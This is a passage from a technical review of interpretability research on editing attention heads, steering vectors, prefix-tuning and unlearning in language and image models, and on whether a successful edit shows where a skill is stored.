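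The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra these results and asked it to fix the problem by editing the weights. It could write code to inspect and change the weights and request 40 test runs, but it could not train the model. Several copies worked independently. One tried individual neurons, directions in the residual stream and various heads before it settled on head 4 in layer 19. It multiplied that head's part of the output projection by 1.5. This changes about 524,000 weights, but in the notation of Attention Head Reweighting it is a single number, β = 0.5.

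The table shows the results on 2,560 practice questions that GPT-6 Astra had not used to design the edit.

| | Original model | Head scaled by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| Answers cut off at the limit | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Answers cut off in a loop | 16.3% | 9.6% |

On another 1,000 questions, which Fan and colleagues kept from all the editors, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4.

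GPT-6 Astra checked its choice of head in two ways. First, halving the head's output lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on the questions it used for diagnosis, while scaling it by 1.5 raised accuracy by the same amount. Second, amplifying the neighbouring head 5 with an equally large weight change lowered accuracy. The second check shows that not every head in the layer improves accuracy when amplified, but a set of randomly chosen heads would be a stronger control than one neighbour.

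The larger gains that Fan and colleagues report on public benchmarks come from their final edit for Qwen3.5-2B, which combines the change to this head with another copy's changes to four heads in layers 11 and 15. On the 1,000 held-out questions, the four-head edit raised accuracy by 1.5 points and the combination raised it by 4.2. In the smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the selected edit changed the attention outputs of 15 layers, so repairing this kind of failure doesn't always involve just one head.

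GPT-6 Astra concluded that scaling the head keeps some answers from entering a loop, but doesn't improve the model's perception of the image once a loop has begun or force the model to stop thinking early. The accuracy gain is consistent with this. The edit let an additional 4.0% of answers finish, and accuracy rose by 3.1 points. It would have risen by about 3.5 points if those answers were right as often as the model's other finished answers. The model could apparently already answer these questions but hadn't been finishing its answers.

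## Whether a successful edit shows where a skill is stored

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a skill is stored in the edited heads, even when the edit works as well as any edit could. Using Inference-Time Intervention, they tested an inference researchers often make, that if adding a vector to certain heads makes a model more truthful, those heads must encode truthfulness.

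### Two kinds of edit at the same heads

Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B and the TruthfulQA questions. Following Li and colleagues' method, they added averaged vectors to the 16 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate probes. They then did the same with 16 different random sets of 16 heads.

Editing the probe-selected heads gave a higher combined score for truthful and informative answers than editing the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. On its own, this result would support Li and colleagues' choice of heads.

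But the probes and the vectors come from the same activations. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its averaged vector will be mostly noise. A random head may therefore fail because the method gives it a poor vector, even though a good one exists. A fair comparison would use the best possible edit at each location.

### Finding the best edit

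Wang and Veitch looked for that edit by training on 6,560 pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question. Their objective, IPO, comes from methods for training models on human preferences:

loss = Σ [log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false)) − 1/(2τ)]²

Here p is a probability in the edited model, p₀ is the same probability in the original model, and τ is a setting that determines the target. Suppose an edit doubles the probability of the true answer and halves that of the false one. The logarithms of p/p₀ are then 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. With τ = 0.2 the target difference is 2.5, so training increases the difference until it reaches that value. This limits how far the edit moves the model from its original behaviour.

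The edit itself is a rank-1 LoRA correction to the matrix W that projects the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Let r be the outputs of all heads in a layer, stacked into one long vector. Training sets two vectors of the same length, a and b, and the correction to W is Wbaᵀ:

(W + Wbaᵀ)r = Wr + (a·r)Wb = W(r + (a·r)b)

Since a·r is a single number, this weight change has exactly the same effect as adding b to the heads' outputs with strength a·r. The strength depends on the input, unlike in Inference-Time Intervention. Because b consists of one short vector per head, Wang and Veitch can confine the edit to chosen heads by setting the other heads' vectors to zero.

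For example, suppose a layer has two heads that each output one number, with r = (2, 1), a = (1, −0.5) and b = (0, 2). The strength is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the second head's output rises from 1 to 4. On another input with r = (0, 1), the strength is −0.5 and the second head's output falls from 1 to 0. The first head's output never changes because the first entry of b is 0.

However, the first head still affects the result because it helps set the strength. Wang and Veitch restrict b but not a, so a "single-head edit" in Alpaca-7B writes through one head's 128 numbers but can use all 4,096 numbers that the layer's heads produce.

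### Random heads catch up

The researchers first trained the correction for all heads in all layers, to find out how well any edit of this kind could do. They describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, although it leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. The answers were almost ideal, both truthful and informative, and far better than those produced with averaged vectors.

The trained edit did about as well when confined to the 16 probe-selected heads, but it often did just as well on the random sets, including sets on which the averaged vectors had failed. Its success on the selected heads alone is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is stored there. As with LoFiT, the edit can work on random heads because later layers receive only the sum of what the heads write.

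Editing sixteen heads might be flexible enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the edit to all heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the same share holds across the model, roughly 200 of its heads would work as well. Edits at the other 19 heads did less well, so location makes some difference, but truthfulness has no single location that an edit could reveal.

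### What "stored here" can mean

Changing a behaviour by editing one location does not show that the behaviour is stored there. A result supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. With 16 heads, the edit works about as well at random locations, so its success is little evidence that the behaviour is stored in the selected ones.

The 24 trials allow a rough calculation for single heads. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads stores truthfulness and editing it always works. Before any experiment, the odds that a given head is the right one are 1 to 1,023. Edits to other heads work about 5 times in 24, so a successful edit multiplies the odds by 24/5, or 4.8. The odds are then about 1 to 213, so the edited head is still very unlikely to be the one that stores truthfulness.

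"Stored here" is also ambiguous. It can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Sense | Claim about a set of heads | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Changing these heads alone can produce the behaviour | Edit them and leave the other heads alone |
| Necessary | The model cannot produce the behaviour without them | Remove them, and compare with removing random heads |
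| Unique | No other set of the same size works as well | Find the best edit at many random sets |
| Task-specific | They matter for this task but not for others | Remove or edit them and test other tasks |

Wang and Veitch showed that several sets of heads are each sufficient, so none is unique. They did not remove any heads, so whether any are necessary remains an open question. A sufficient location is enough for someone who only wants a more truthful model, but monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires a location that is unique, or at least necessary, because otherwise the behaviour could change while those heads stay the same.

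### The same problem with facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found a similar gap for facts in feed-forward layers. Earlier work had located facts with causal tracing. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about the Space Needle. Adding noise to the representation of "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original values at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect of those layers is the fraction of the lost probability that returns, so if the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5.

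"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested ROME, a method that changes a fact by altering one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, on 652 facts known to GPT-J, at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best at layers with large tracing effects. The tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variation in how well the edits worked, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

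ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Tracing explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the same kind of noise that tracing uses.

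Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may correctly show where a fact passes through the model without showing the best place to change it.

### Planting knowledge in a known place

In both of these studies, the method used to find the location might have been wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with seven and eight billion parameters on facts about fictitious authors, allowing only a random 10% of the rows in the feed-forward layers' output matrices to change. They then trained the models to forget those facts, changing either the same rows or an equally large random set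 elsewhere.

The true location had no detectable advantage over a random one. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge, every p-value was above 0.3. Five runs per condition may be too few to detect small differences, but the random location sometimes scored higher.

A later study suggests that location can affect how long a change lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details in known weights. The best existing unlearning method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that changed only the weights where the details were planted. Yet SimNPO's changes were barely related to where the knowledge was stored. They scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.915 for the oracle.

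The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other personal data to see whether the forgotten details would come back. Fewer email addresses resurfaced after the oracle's edit than after any other, but for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not be due to location alone. Lee and colleagues used the same objective at both locations but did not test whether the knowledge could be brought back. Location may matter little for changing a model's answers but more for making the change permanent.

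### Backup heads

One way to test whether a head is necessary is to switch it off and check whether performance falls, but other heads may take over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. They studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

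At the end of the sentence, three heads called Name Movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream. The researchers removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about other people. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads were now supplying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like Name Movers, while the rest had attended to the names in other ways.

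The Name Movers normally do most of this work, even though ablating them causes only a 5% drop. Ablation measures how much worse the model performs without a head after the rest of the model has adjusted, which can be far less than the head contributes when it is present.

Backup heads account for only part of the adjustment. GPT-2 small also has negative heads, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have made likely. When the Name Movers are removed, these heads attend less to the name and suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery in this task to two such heads.

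In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text in several model families. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the fall in the correct next token's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, and ablation understates the head's direct contribution by 60%. The amount of repair varies greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensates, and removing a helpful head improves the prediction.

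Perhaps 30% of this repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, and one head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing that head shrinks the divisor enough to raise all scores by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

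Researchers still sometimes ignore this problem. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a component dispensable if replacing its output has a negligible effect, and cites the GPT-2 study that discovered backup heads. It uses such measurements to decide which heads should keep full attention and which can use a form that needs less compute. A mistake here probably does little harm, because the model is trained further afterwards, but the same mistake would be serious in a claim about where a skill is stored.

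A better test removes heads in combination, because a model may contain overlapping groups of heads that are each sufficient but not necessary, like those Nam and colleagues inferred from their gates. A model with many heads has too many combinations to try them all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified 26 heads that kept 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name when the other heads were replaced by averages. But when they searched for combinations whose removal would affect this circuit and the whole model differently, they found large discrepancies, so even this careful account was incomplete.

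### Objections to the truthfulness experiment

One could object that truthfulness is more a disposition than a task. Many different changes could raise a TruthfulQA score, including a habit of denying or qualifying popular beliefs, so many heads might be able to produce one of them. Fewer changes might work for a task that requires particular information. Function vectors partly fit this view, since averages taken from random heads almost never work. But LoFiT achieved nearly the full gain with random heads on a task about family relationships, and the experiments on editing and unlearning involved specific facts.

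The trained edit works at random heads only because training can find a way to the desired behaviour from almost anywhere. This supports rather than weakens Wang and Veitch's conclusion that the success of a powerful edit is little evidence of where a skill is stored. The result does not depend entirely on a strength that varies with the input, because LoFiT's fixed offsets also did well at random heads.

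A weaker edit could in principle be more informative, because an averaged vector contains only information that was already in a head's output. But its success at the probe-selected heads mainly shows that their outputs differ between true and false answers, which the probes had already established. This success isn't independent evidence that the model relies on those heads to answer truthfully.

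The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write neither. LoFiT's results are consistent with this, since choosing heads helped most on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch caution that the multiple-choice advantage is not rigorous evidence of localization either.

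### Tests on other behaviours

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested whether editing a set of heads can control a model's behaviour and whether that behaviour depends on the same heads. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how strongly the heads attend to the relevant part of an image, and compared each set with random heads from the same layers.

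The steering test forced the heads to attend either to the image with the right answer or to a wrong one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer differed between the two cases. The masking test stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much that probability fell, adjusting for unrelated images. The table shows the results for the set with the largest masking effect.

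| Test | Selected heads | Random heads, average |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Masking | 0.126 | −0.001 |

None of the 12 sets of heads steered the model better than its random counterparts, but masking did distinguish some of them from random sets. The two strongest sets scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets when masked. So a set of heads can be important to the model without being a better place than others to steer it.

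In this experiment, steering scores for individual random sets drawn from matching layers ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparison with a single random set could make almost any selection look good or bad. Kadir and Sonntag used a very strong intervention, and a small trial suggested that with weaker steering, several selected sets might outperform random ones.

For spatial relations, the choice of heads did matter. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), steering one to 12 selected heads improved accuracy in three image-and-text models, and steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. But steering the selected heads also affected answers to general questions about images more than steering random heads did, which suggests the selected heads are not task-specific.

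How researchers select heads can also matter. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) choose heads whose outputs resemble the model's vectors for relevant words, such as insults when the aim is to reduce toxicity. In Mistral-7B, adding averaged vectors to 42 such heads lowered a toxicity score from 0.237 to 0.003, while Inference-Time Intervention, which selects heads with probes, lowered it to 0.102. A probe may find heads that detect toxic content but do little to produce it. But the word-based edit also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.2 to 13.0, while the probe-based edit raised it to 8.1. Some of the word-based edit's advantage may therefore come from a stronger intervention.

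Researchers can also locate a behaviour but fail to change it there. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied maths solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then continues correctly. In five models, the choice of sign mostly emerged in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream there reversed 13 of 14 errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B. In Phi-4 it reversed almost none, although 97% of that model's errors on one of the two tasks arose in the same late region, the highest share of any model. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contribute to the choice of sign, and their combined effect is usually too large for the edit to overturn.

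Some computations depend mostly on a few connections in the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two tasks based on the small algebraic groups Q8 and D8. For Q8, cutting one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect. Cutting matched control connections did not remove the effect, and restoring the original connection brought the effect back. For D8, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%. Da Silva and colleagues found a similar contrast between base models and models trained further after pretraining. The further-trained models did better than base models when a function vector included many heads, which may mean that the extra training spreads access to task information more widely.

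## What edits to head activations cannot do

Training can find a useful edit at almost any head, but masks, scales and offsets all act after the model has computed the head's attention weights. They change the head's output but not which tokens it attends to in that layer. Research on prefix-tuning, an older way of adapting models, suggests that such edits therefore cannot adapt a model to some tasks.

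### Prefix-tuning as an edit of head outputs

Prefix-tuning places a few trained vectors in front of the input at every attention layer. Heads can attend to these vectors as if they were tokens, while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words, so they allow more control than a written prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced the method and reported that results improved as the prefix grew, up to 200 vectors for summarizing text and 10 for describing tables, and got slightly worse beyond that.

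Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does to a head. At any given token, the head has a positive score eⱼ for each token j that it can read. The attention weight Aⱼ is that score's share of the total:

Aⱼ = eⱼ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

A single prefix vector adds its own score, e₀, to the total. Call its share a. The real tokens then divide the remaining 1 − a in the same proportions as before:

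new Aⱼ = eⱼ / (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ) = (1 − a)Aⱼ

The head's output is the average of the value vectors with these weights, so

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × v

where v is the value vector that the head computes from the prefix.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, 3 and 1, so they get 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. If a prefix vector with a score of 10 is added, it gets half of the attention, and the tokens' shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%. The first token still gets twice as much as the second. If the old output was (2,4) and the prefix's value vector v is (6,0), the new output is their average, (4,2).

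Prefix-tuning shrinks a head's output and adds a multiple of a fixed vector. It is slightly more flexible than a fixed offset, because the share of attention on the prefix depends on how well the current token matches it. But if a head attends more to the first token than to the second, no prefix can reverse that order in the same layer. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices used to compute the attention scores.

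A longer prefix gives the head several vectors to mix, so the direction of the addition can vary too. But in practice, Petrov and colleagues found that heads divided their attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input was. They suspect this is because each vector has to both attract attention and supply the right content, and these requirements conflict.

### Tasks seen and unseen in pretraining

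Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers, where they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. One model had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Others had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number, and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which of the four tasks to do. The table gives accuracy after training on a single target task.

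| Pretraining | Layers | Target task | Prefix-tuning | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | 1 | Sorting down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks | 1 | Sorting down | 90% | – |
| Four tasks | 40 | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% | – |
| Four tasks | 40 | Counting | 1% | – |
| Four tasks | 4 | Counting | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

In the counting task, the model replaces each number with how often it occurs, so 3, 1, 3, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1.

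The first two rows fit the theory well. The model that could only sort in ascending order attended to the smallest numbers first. Descending order requires the opposite attention pattern. Full fine-tuning produced that pattern, but a prefix could not. The model with four tasks already had one head that attended to the smallest numbers first and another that attended to the largest, so a prefix only had to shift the attention output in a direction that made the feed-forward layer select one of the available answers. The third row shows that a prefix can also combine two skills the model already had to perform a task it had never seen.

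The LoRA experiment shows that a prefix learns less than an equally large weight change, but it does not show that attention is the reason. The LoRA correction had exactly as many trainable numbers as the 12-vector prefix, so the prefix did not fail simply for lack of size. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers and left every attention matrix unchanged, so counting can't have required new attention matrices. LoRA may still have changed where later heads attend by changing their inputs, but a prefix can do that too.

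### What changes in later layers

The formula for a prefix covers only the layer in which the head sits. Later layers compute their attention from states that the edit has already altered. Petrov and colleagues worked through this effect for a prefix, and the algebra is shorter for a fixed offset. Ignore normalization and feed-forward layers, and let xᵢ be the state at the token that is reading and xⱼ the state at a token it can read. Before the model turns them into positive numbers, the scores have the form xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where H combines the head's query and key matrices. Adding v to every state gives:

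(xᵢ + v)ᵀH(xⱼ + v) = xᵢᵀHxⱼ + vᵀHxⱼ + terms without j

The terms without j are the same for every token being attended to, so they cancel when the model converts the scores into shares of attention, and only vᵀHxⱼ matters. This term makes token j attract more or less attention, by the same amount for every token that attends to it. An offset could thus make later heads attend more to large numbers. Counting, however, requires each number to attend to copies of itself. An offset could not create that pattern unless H already produced it, whereas fine-tuning can change H directly.

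This does not prove a limit on whole models, because feed-forward layers can turn a constant shift into a complicated change. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which one trained vector determines the response to every possible input token. The vector works as a lookup table, and the model's weights are specially designed to look up the right entry. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers, argues that prompting can approximate any function in a broad class arbitrarily closely. But their earlier paper also describes weights for which no prefix can help, because the feed-forward layers erase the input. What a model can learn from a prefix therefore depends on its weights, and nothing in ordinary pretraining favors this kind of lookup mechanism.

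### A dispute about attention patterns

Prefix-tuning has lost ground to LoRA in larger language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, doubt that this is because it cannot rearrange attention. They found that prefix-tuning changed the attention among real tokens considerably in modern models but still performed poorly.

Their evidence on attention is limited, consisting mainly of last-layer attention maps for one example from each of two datasets. They also compared the layer-18 internal states of adapted versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means the same. A 32-vector prefix lowered the similarity to 0.82, while LoRA left it at 0.998. The prefix therefore disturbed the model's states, but states can change without any change in relative attention. Even a changed attention pattern in the last layer is compatible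 with the formula, since the prefix has altered that layer's inputs.

Wang and colleagues blame the share a instead. If the scores of the real tokens add up to 10 and the prefix scores 10, the prefix gets half the attention and the input loses half its influence. If the text is much longer and its scores add up to 990, the same prefix gets only 1% of the attention and has almost no effect. Lengthening the prefix helps with long texts but takes too much attention away from short ones.

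Their method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, avoids this competition by adding the trained part after the attention step:

new output = old output + φ(q)M

Here q is the head's query, the vector that the model compares with other tokens to compute the scores. φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. The old output keeps its full size, however long the text is.

Wang and colleagues trained on one example per class: six questions about dates, 28 online comments labelled by emotion, and 14 Wikipedia abstracts labelled by topic. The table gives accuracy for LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

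| Method | Dates | Emotions | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 21.3% | 5.6% | 61.3% |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 71.2% | 45.2% | 92.7% |
| LoRA | 67.4% | 36.2% | 90.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38.8% | 32.7% | 92.6% |

Including the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the new method beat prefix-tuning by 29.4 points on average and LoRA by 8.1.

These results support Wang and colleagues' argument better than their attention maps do. PrefixMemory-Tuning is an offset to head outputs, though one that varies with the query, and it leaves the attention weights in its own layer unchanged. It greatly outperformed prefix-tuning without removing the restriction that Petrov and colleagues identified, so the restriction can't be the main problem on these tasks. It could still matter on others, because a chat model can probably recognize emotions and topics before it is tuned, while the sorting and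 counting experiments used tasks that the models had never seen.

PrefixMemory-Tuning is also a large edit, with 16.9 million trained parameters in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, more than a thousand times as many as LoFiT uses in a model of that size. Its success shows what an edit can do when it responds to the input in detail, but that result doesn't extend to edits that use a single vector per head.

### When an activation edit can match a weight change

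An edit with no restrictions can match any fine-tuned model, because one could record the difference between the tuned and original states for each input and add it to the original states. The more useful question is how closely a simple edit can match a fine-tuned model. Adila and colleagues address this for edits to the whole residual stream at the end of each layer, not to individual heads.

For small changes, edits and weight updates have similar effects, but Adila and colleagues also show where their effects differ. In a one-coordinate version of their example, a layer takes in x and outputs x + F(x). The feed-forward part F leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

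| Version of the layer | Result for x = 3 | Result for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | −1 |
| Weight change that doubles F | 9 | −1 |
| Edit that multiplies the result by 1.5 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Offset of 3 | 9 | 2 |

The weight change affects only the output of F, so it leaves the second result unchanged. An edit at the end of the layer acts on the sum x + F(x), so it can't adjust the two parts separately. However, the edit can change the result for x = −1, while rescaling F can't, because F is zero there. Using both makes it possible to weight x and F(x) independently. Real layers have thousands of coordinates, so an edit alone can often adjust the two parts separately, but it may need very large coefficients to do so.

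This analysis concerns changes to feed-forward weights, so it doesn't establish that an edit can have the same effect as changing a head's queries and keys. Adila and colleagues also caution that their approximation may fail for large changes.

Their experiments compare head edits with edits to the whole stream, using about the same number of trainable values. The stream edit here is one fixed vector per layer. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks in common sense, maths and nested list operations.

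| Model | Full fine-tuning | Stream vectors | LoFiT (heads) | JoLA (heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.9 | 54.3 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.8 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

Editing the residual stream was clearly better than editing heads in the two Llama models, but not in the other two models. Most of the gap in Llama-3.1-8B comes from Winogrande, where the stream vectors scored 86.6% while LoFiT and JoLA scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The head edits evidently learned nothing on that task, possibly because training failed. On the other five tasks the gap was only about 1.5 points. Lai, Fraser and Titov had found that JoLA's edits worked better on heads, so the best site probably depends on the model, the task and how well the training goes.

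Training weights and activations together can express more than training either alone, as the toy example shows, but it brought little practical benefit in the experiments by Adila and colleagues. The headline gain of 3.8 points is over LoRA of rank 8, on yes-or-no questions in Llama-3.2-1B. LoRA of rank 16, which has slightly more trainable parameters than the combination, came within 0.1 points of it. Across nine pairs of model and task, the combination beat every method used alone three times, by at most 0.6 points. It tied for the best score twice and fell short four times. Adila and colleagues forced the two parts to write in perpendicular directions, because otherwise both tended to learn the same change.

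The edits did well with reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on school maths problems rose from 10.2% to 81.5% with LoRA, and to 84.7% with an edit that had one-thirteenth as many trainable parameters.

### Reinforcement learning and new content in image models

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026), Meral, Oktay and colleagues asked how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a constant vector can reproduce. They studied transformers that make images or videos by gradually removing noise. Their edits, like those of Adila and colleagues, act on the residual stream after each block, not on heads.

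One study took models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to draw legible text or make images that people prefer. It then trained vectors to make the original model's predictions match the improved model's. The vectors can differ between blocks and between early and late stages of denoising, but they are the same for every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they contain 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA correction from reinforcement learning.

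The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. Averaging the difference in activations recovered 21.5% of the gain in drawing text, compared with 94.4% for trained vectors. Meral and colleagues also trained the vectors alone with reinforcement learning, starting from zero, and got slightly more than the original gain on both text and human preference.

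One set of vectors can help a model draw whatever words a prompt requests, even though the vectors don't contain those words. They seem to help the image tokens use the words already in the prompt. The researchers traced the effect to attention from image tokens to text tokens. When they made the image tokens attend to the unedited model's representation of the text, only 20.5% of the gain in drawing text remained. The same test on the model improved by reinforcement learning left 26.4% of its gain.

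If an edit shifts the keys of all text tokens by the same vector, a head can give more attention to the text as a whole and less to the image, but the proportions within the text stay the same. The algebra is similar to that of prefix-tuning. In the actual model, normalization makes the shift differ between tokens, so the proportions within the text can change somewhat.

Meral and colleagues then tried to reproduce supervised training that had taught a model to draw a new subject from a few pictures. Six of the subjects were people the researchers had invented, so the original model could not have known them. The table compares the vectors with LoRA corrections of the same size that were trained to imitate the same models.

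| Source of the gain | Share recovered by vectors | Share recovered by LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: drawing text | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Reinforcement learning: human preference | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning: arranging objects | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Reinforcement learning: video quality | 111.9% | 69.7% |
| Supervised training: six fictional people | 68–83% | 81–91% |
| Supervised training: four other subjects | 73–95% | 94–100% |

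With reinforcement learning, vectors and LoRA differed by no more than the margin of error on the three image tasks, but LoRA was better for new subjects. The vectors reproduced a subject's general appearance but missed details, such as the painted face of a toy cat. With vectors, the model often drew a fictional person as someone similar but recognizably different.

Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. A control experiment supports part of this view. When they replaced the learned weight changes with random ones and trained vectors to imitate the result, the vectors reduced the mismatch by 33–44%, compared with 69–87% for the learned changes. So most weight changes don't behave like a constant shift, but those from reinforcement learning largely do.

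The contrast with supervised training is less clear because the two kinds of training also had different goals. Reinforcement learning improved general skills, while supervised training added particular faces and objects. Supervised training on a skill the model already has might be just as easy to imitate. These experiments also don't involve language models, although Meral and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning on maths matched or nearly matched full training.

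### Writing a new behaviour into a head

Prefixes and steering vectors rely on training to find the right edit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) instead calculated edits from a model's weights and tried to install behaviours the model didn't have. Oskin trained the model from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2 small.

The simplest behaviour was "after word A, say word B", for randomly chosen pairs of common words. One way to install it is to edit a single little-used feed-forward unit so that it responds to A and promotes B. This moved B from 578th place to first in the model's predictions after A, and raised the prediction error on other text by only 0.25%.

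Oskin then tried the same with one channel of an attention head, meaning one component of its value vector together with the weights that read and write it, and left the queries and keys unchanged. This also put B in first place after A, but it needed eight times the strength and raised the error by about 10%. Oskin counted an edit as successful if B reached the top ten after A, B did not rise elsewhere, and the error rose by less than 10%. By this standard, 10% of edits to attention channels succeeded, compared with 32% of edits to feed-forward units.

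A head averages over the tokens it attends to, so a signal from A arrives mixed with signals from other tokens, and the edit has to be much stronger to have the same effect. In a separate test, choosing the head that picked up A most clearly raised the success rate to 8%, compared with 1% for the quietest channel in the layer.

Strengthening what a head already does is evidently much more reliable than giving it something new to do. Amplifying an existing channel moved the words it normally promotes in the expected direction in 88–91% of trials, nearly as often as for feed-forward units.

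Oskin got better results by also changing how the head computes attention. This edit adds a term to the attention scores so that the head attends to a chosen word C wherever it occurred earlier in the text. The head then marks the current token, and a new feed-forward unit two layers later detects the mark and promotes B. Over 24 combinations of words, B had a median rank of 29 when C had occurred and 4,970 when it had not. For 54% of the combinations, at least one setting brought B into the top ten within the error limit.

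That figure isn't comparable with the 10% for value-only edits, because it counts the best of many settings for each combination, while the 10% counts individual trials. The second design also has help from a feed-forward unit. These results, from one small model, therefore don't show that a head can learn something new only through its queries and keys. But the rule about C requires a head to find a particular word anywhere in the text, and if no head already does that, changing values alone can't make one do it.

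The edits in these experiments are also more powerful than a fixed offset. Even the value-only version's effect depends on A, whereas an offset that promotes B directly would promote it after every word. Changing the queries and keys goes beyond editing activations, since it changes how the head's attention is computed.

### Eliciting more than teaching

The best evidence that edits mainly elicit existing abilities comes from the small transformers, because Petrov and colleagues controlled what those models had learned. Researchers seldom know whether a large model had an ability before the edit, so treating a successful edit as proof that it did would be circular. Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix-tuning to find out which skills a model has, reasoning that failure probably means the model lacks the skill. But failure can also result from poor training or from competition between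 the prefix and the input, as the PrefixMemory-Tuning results show.

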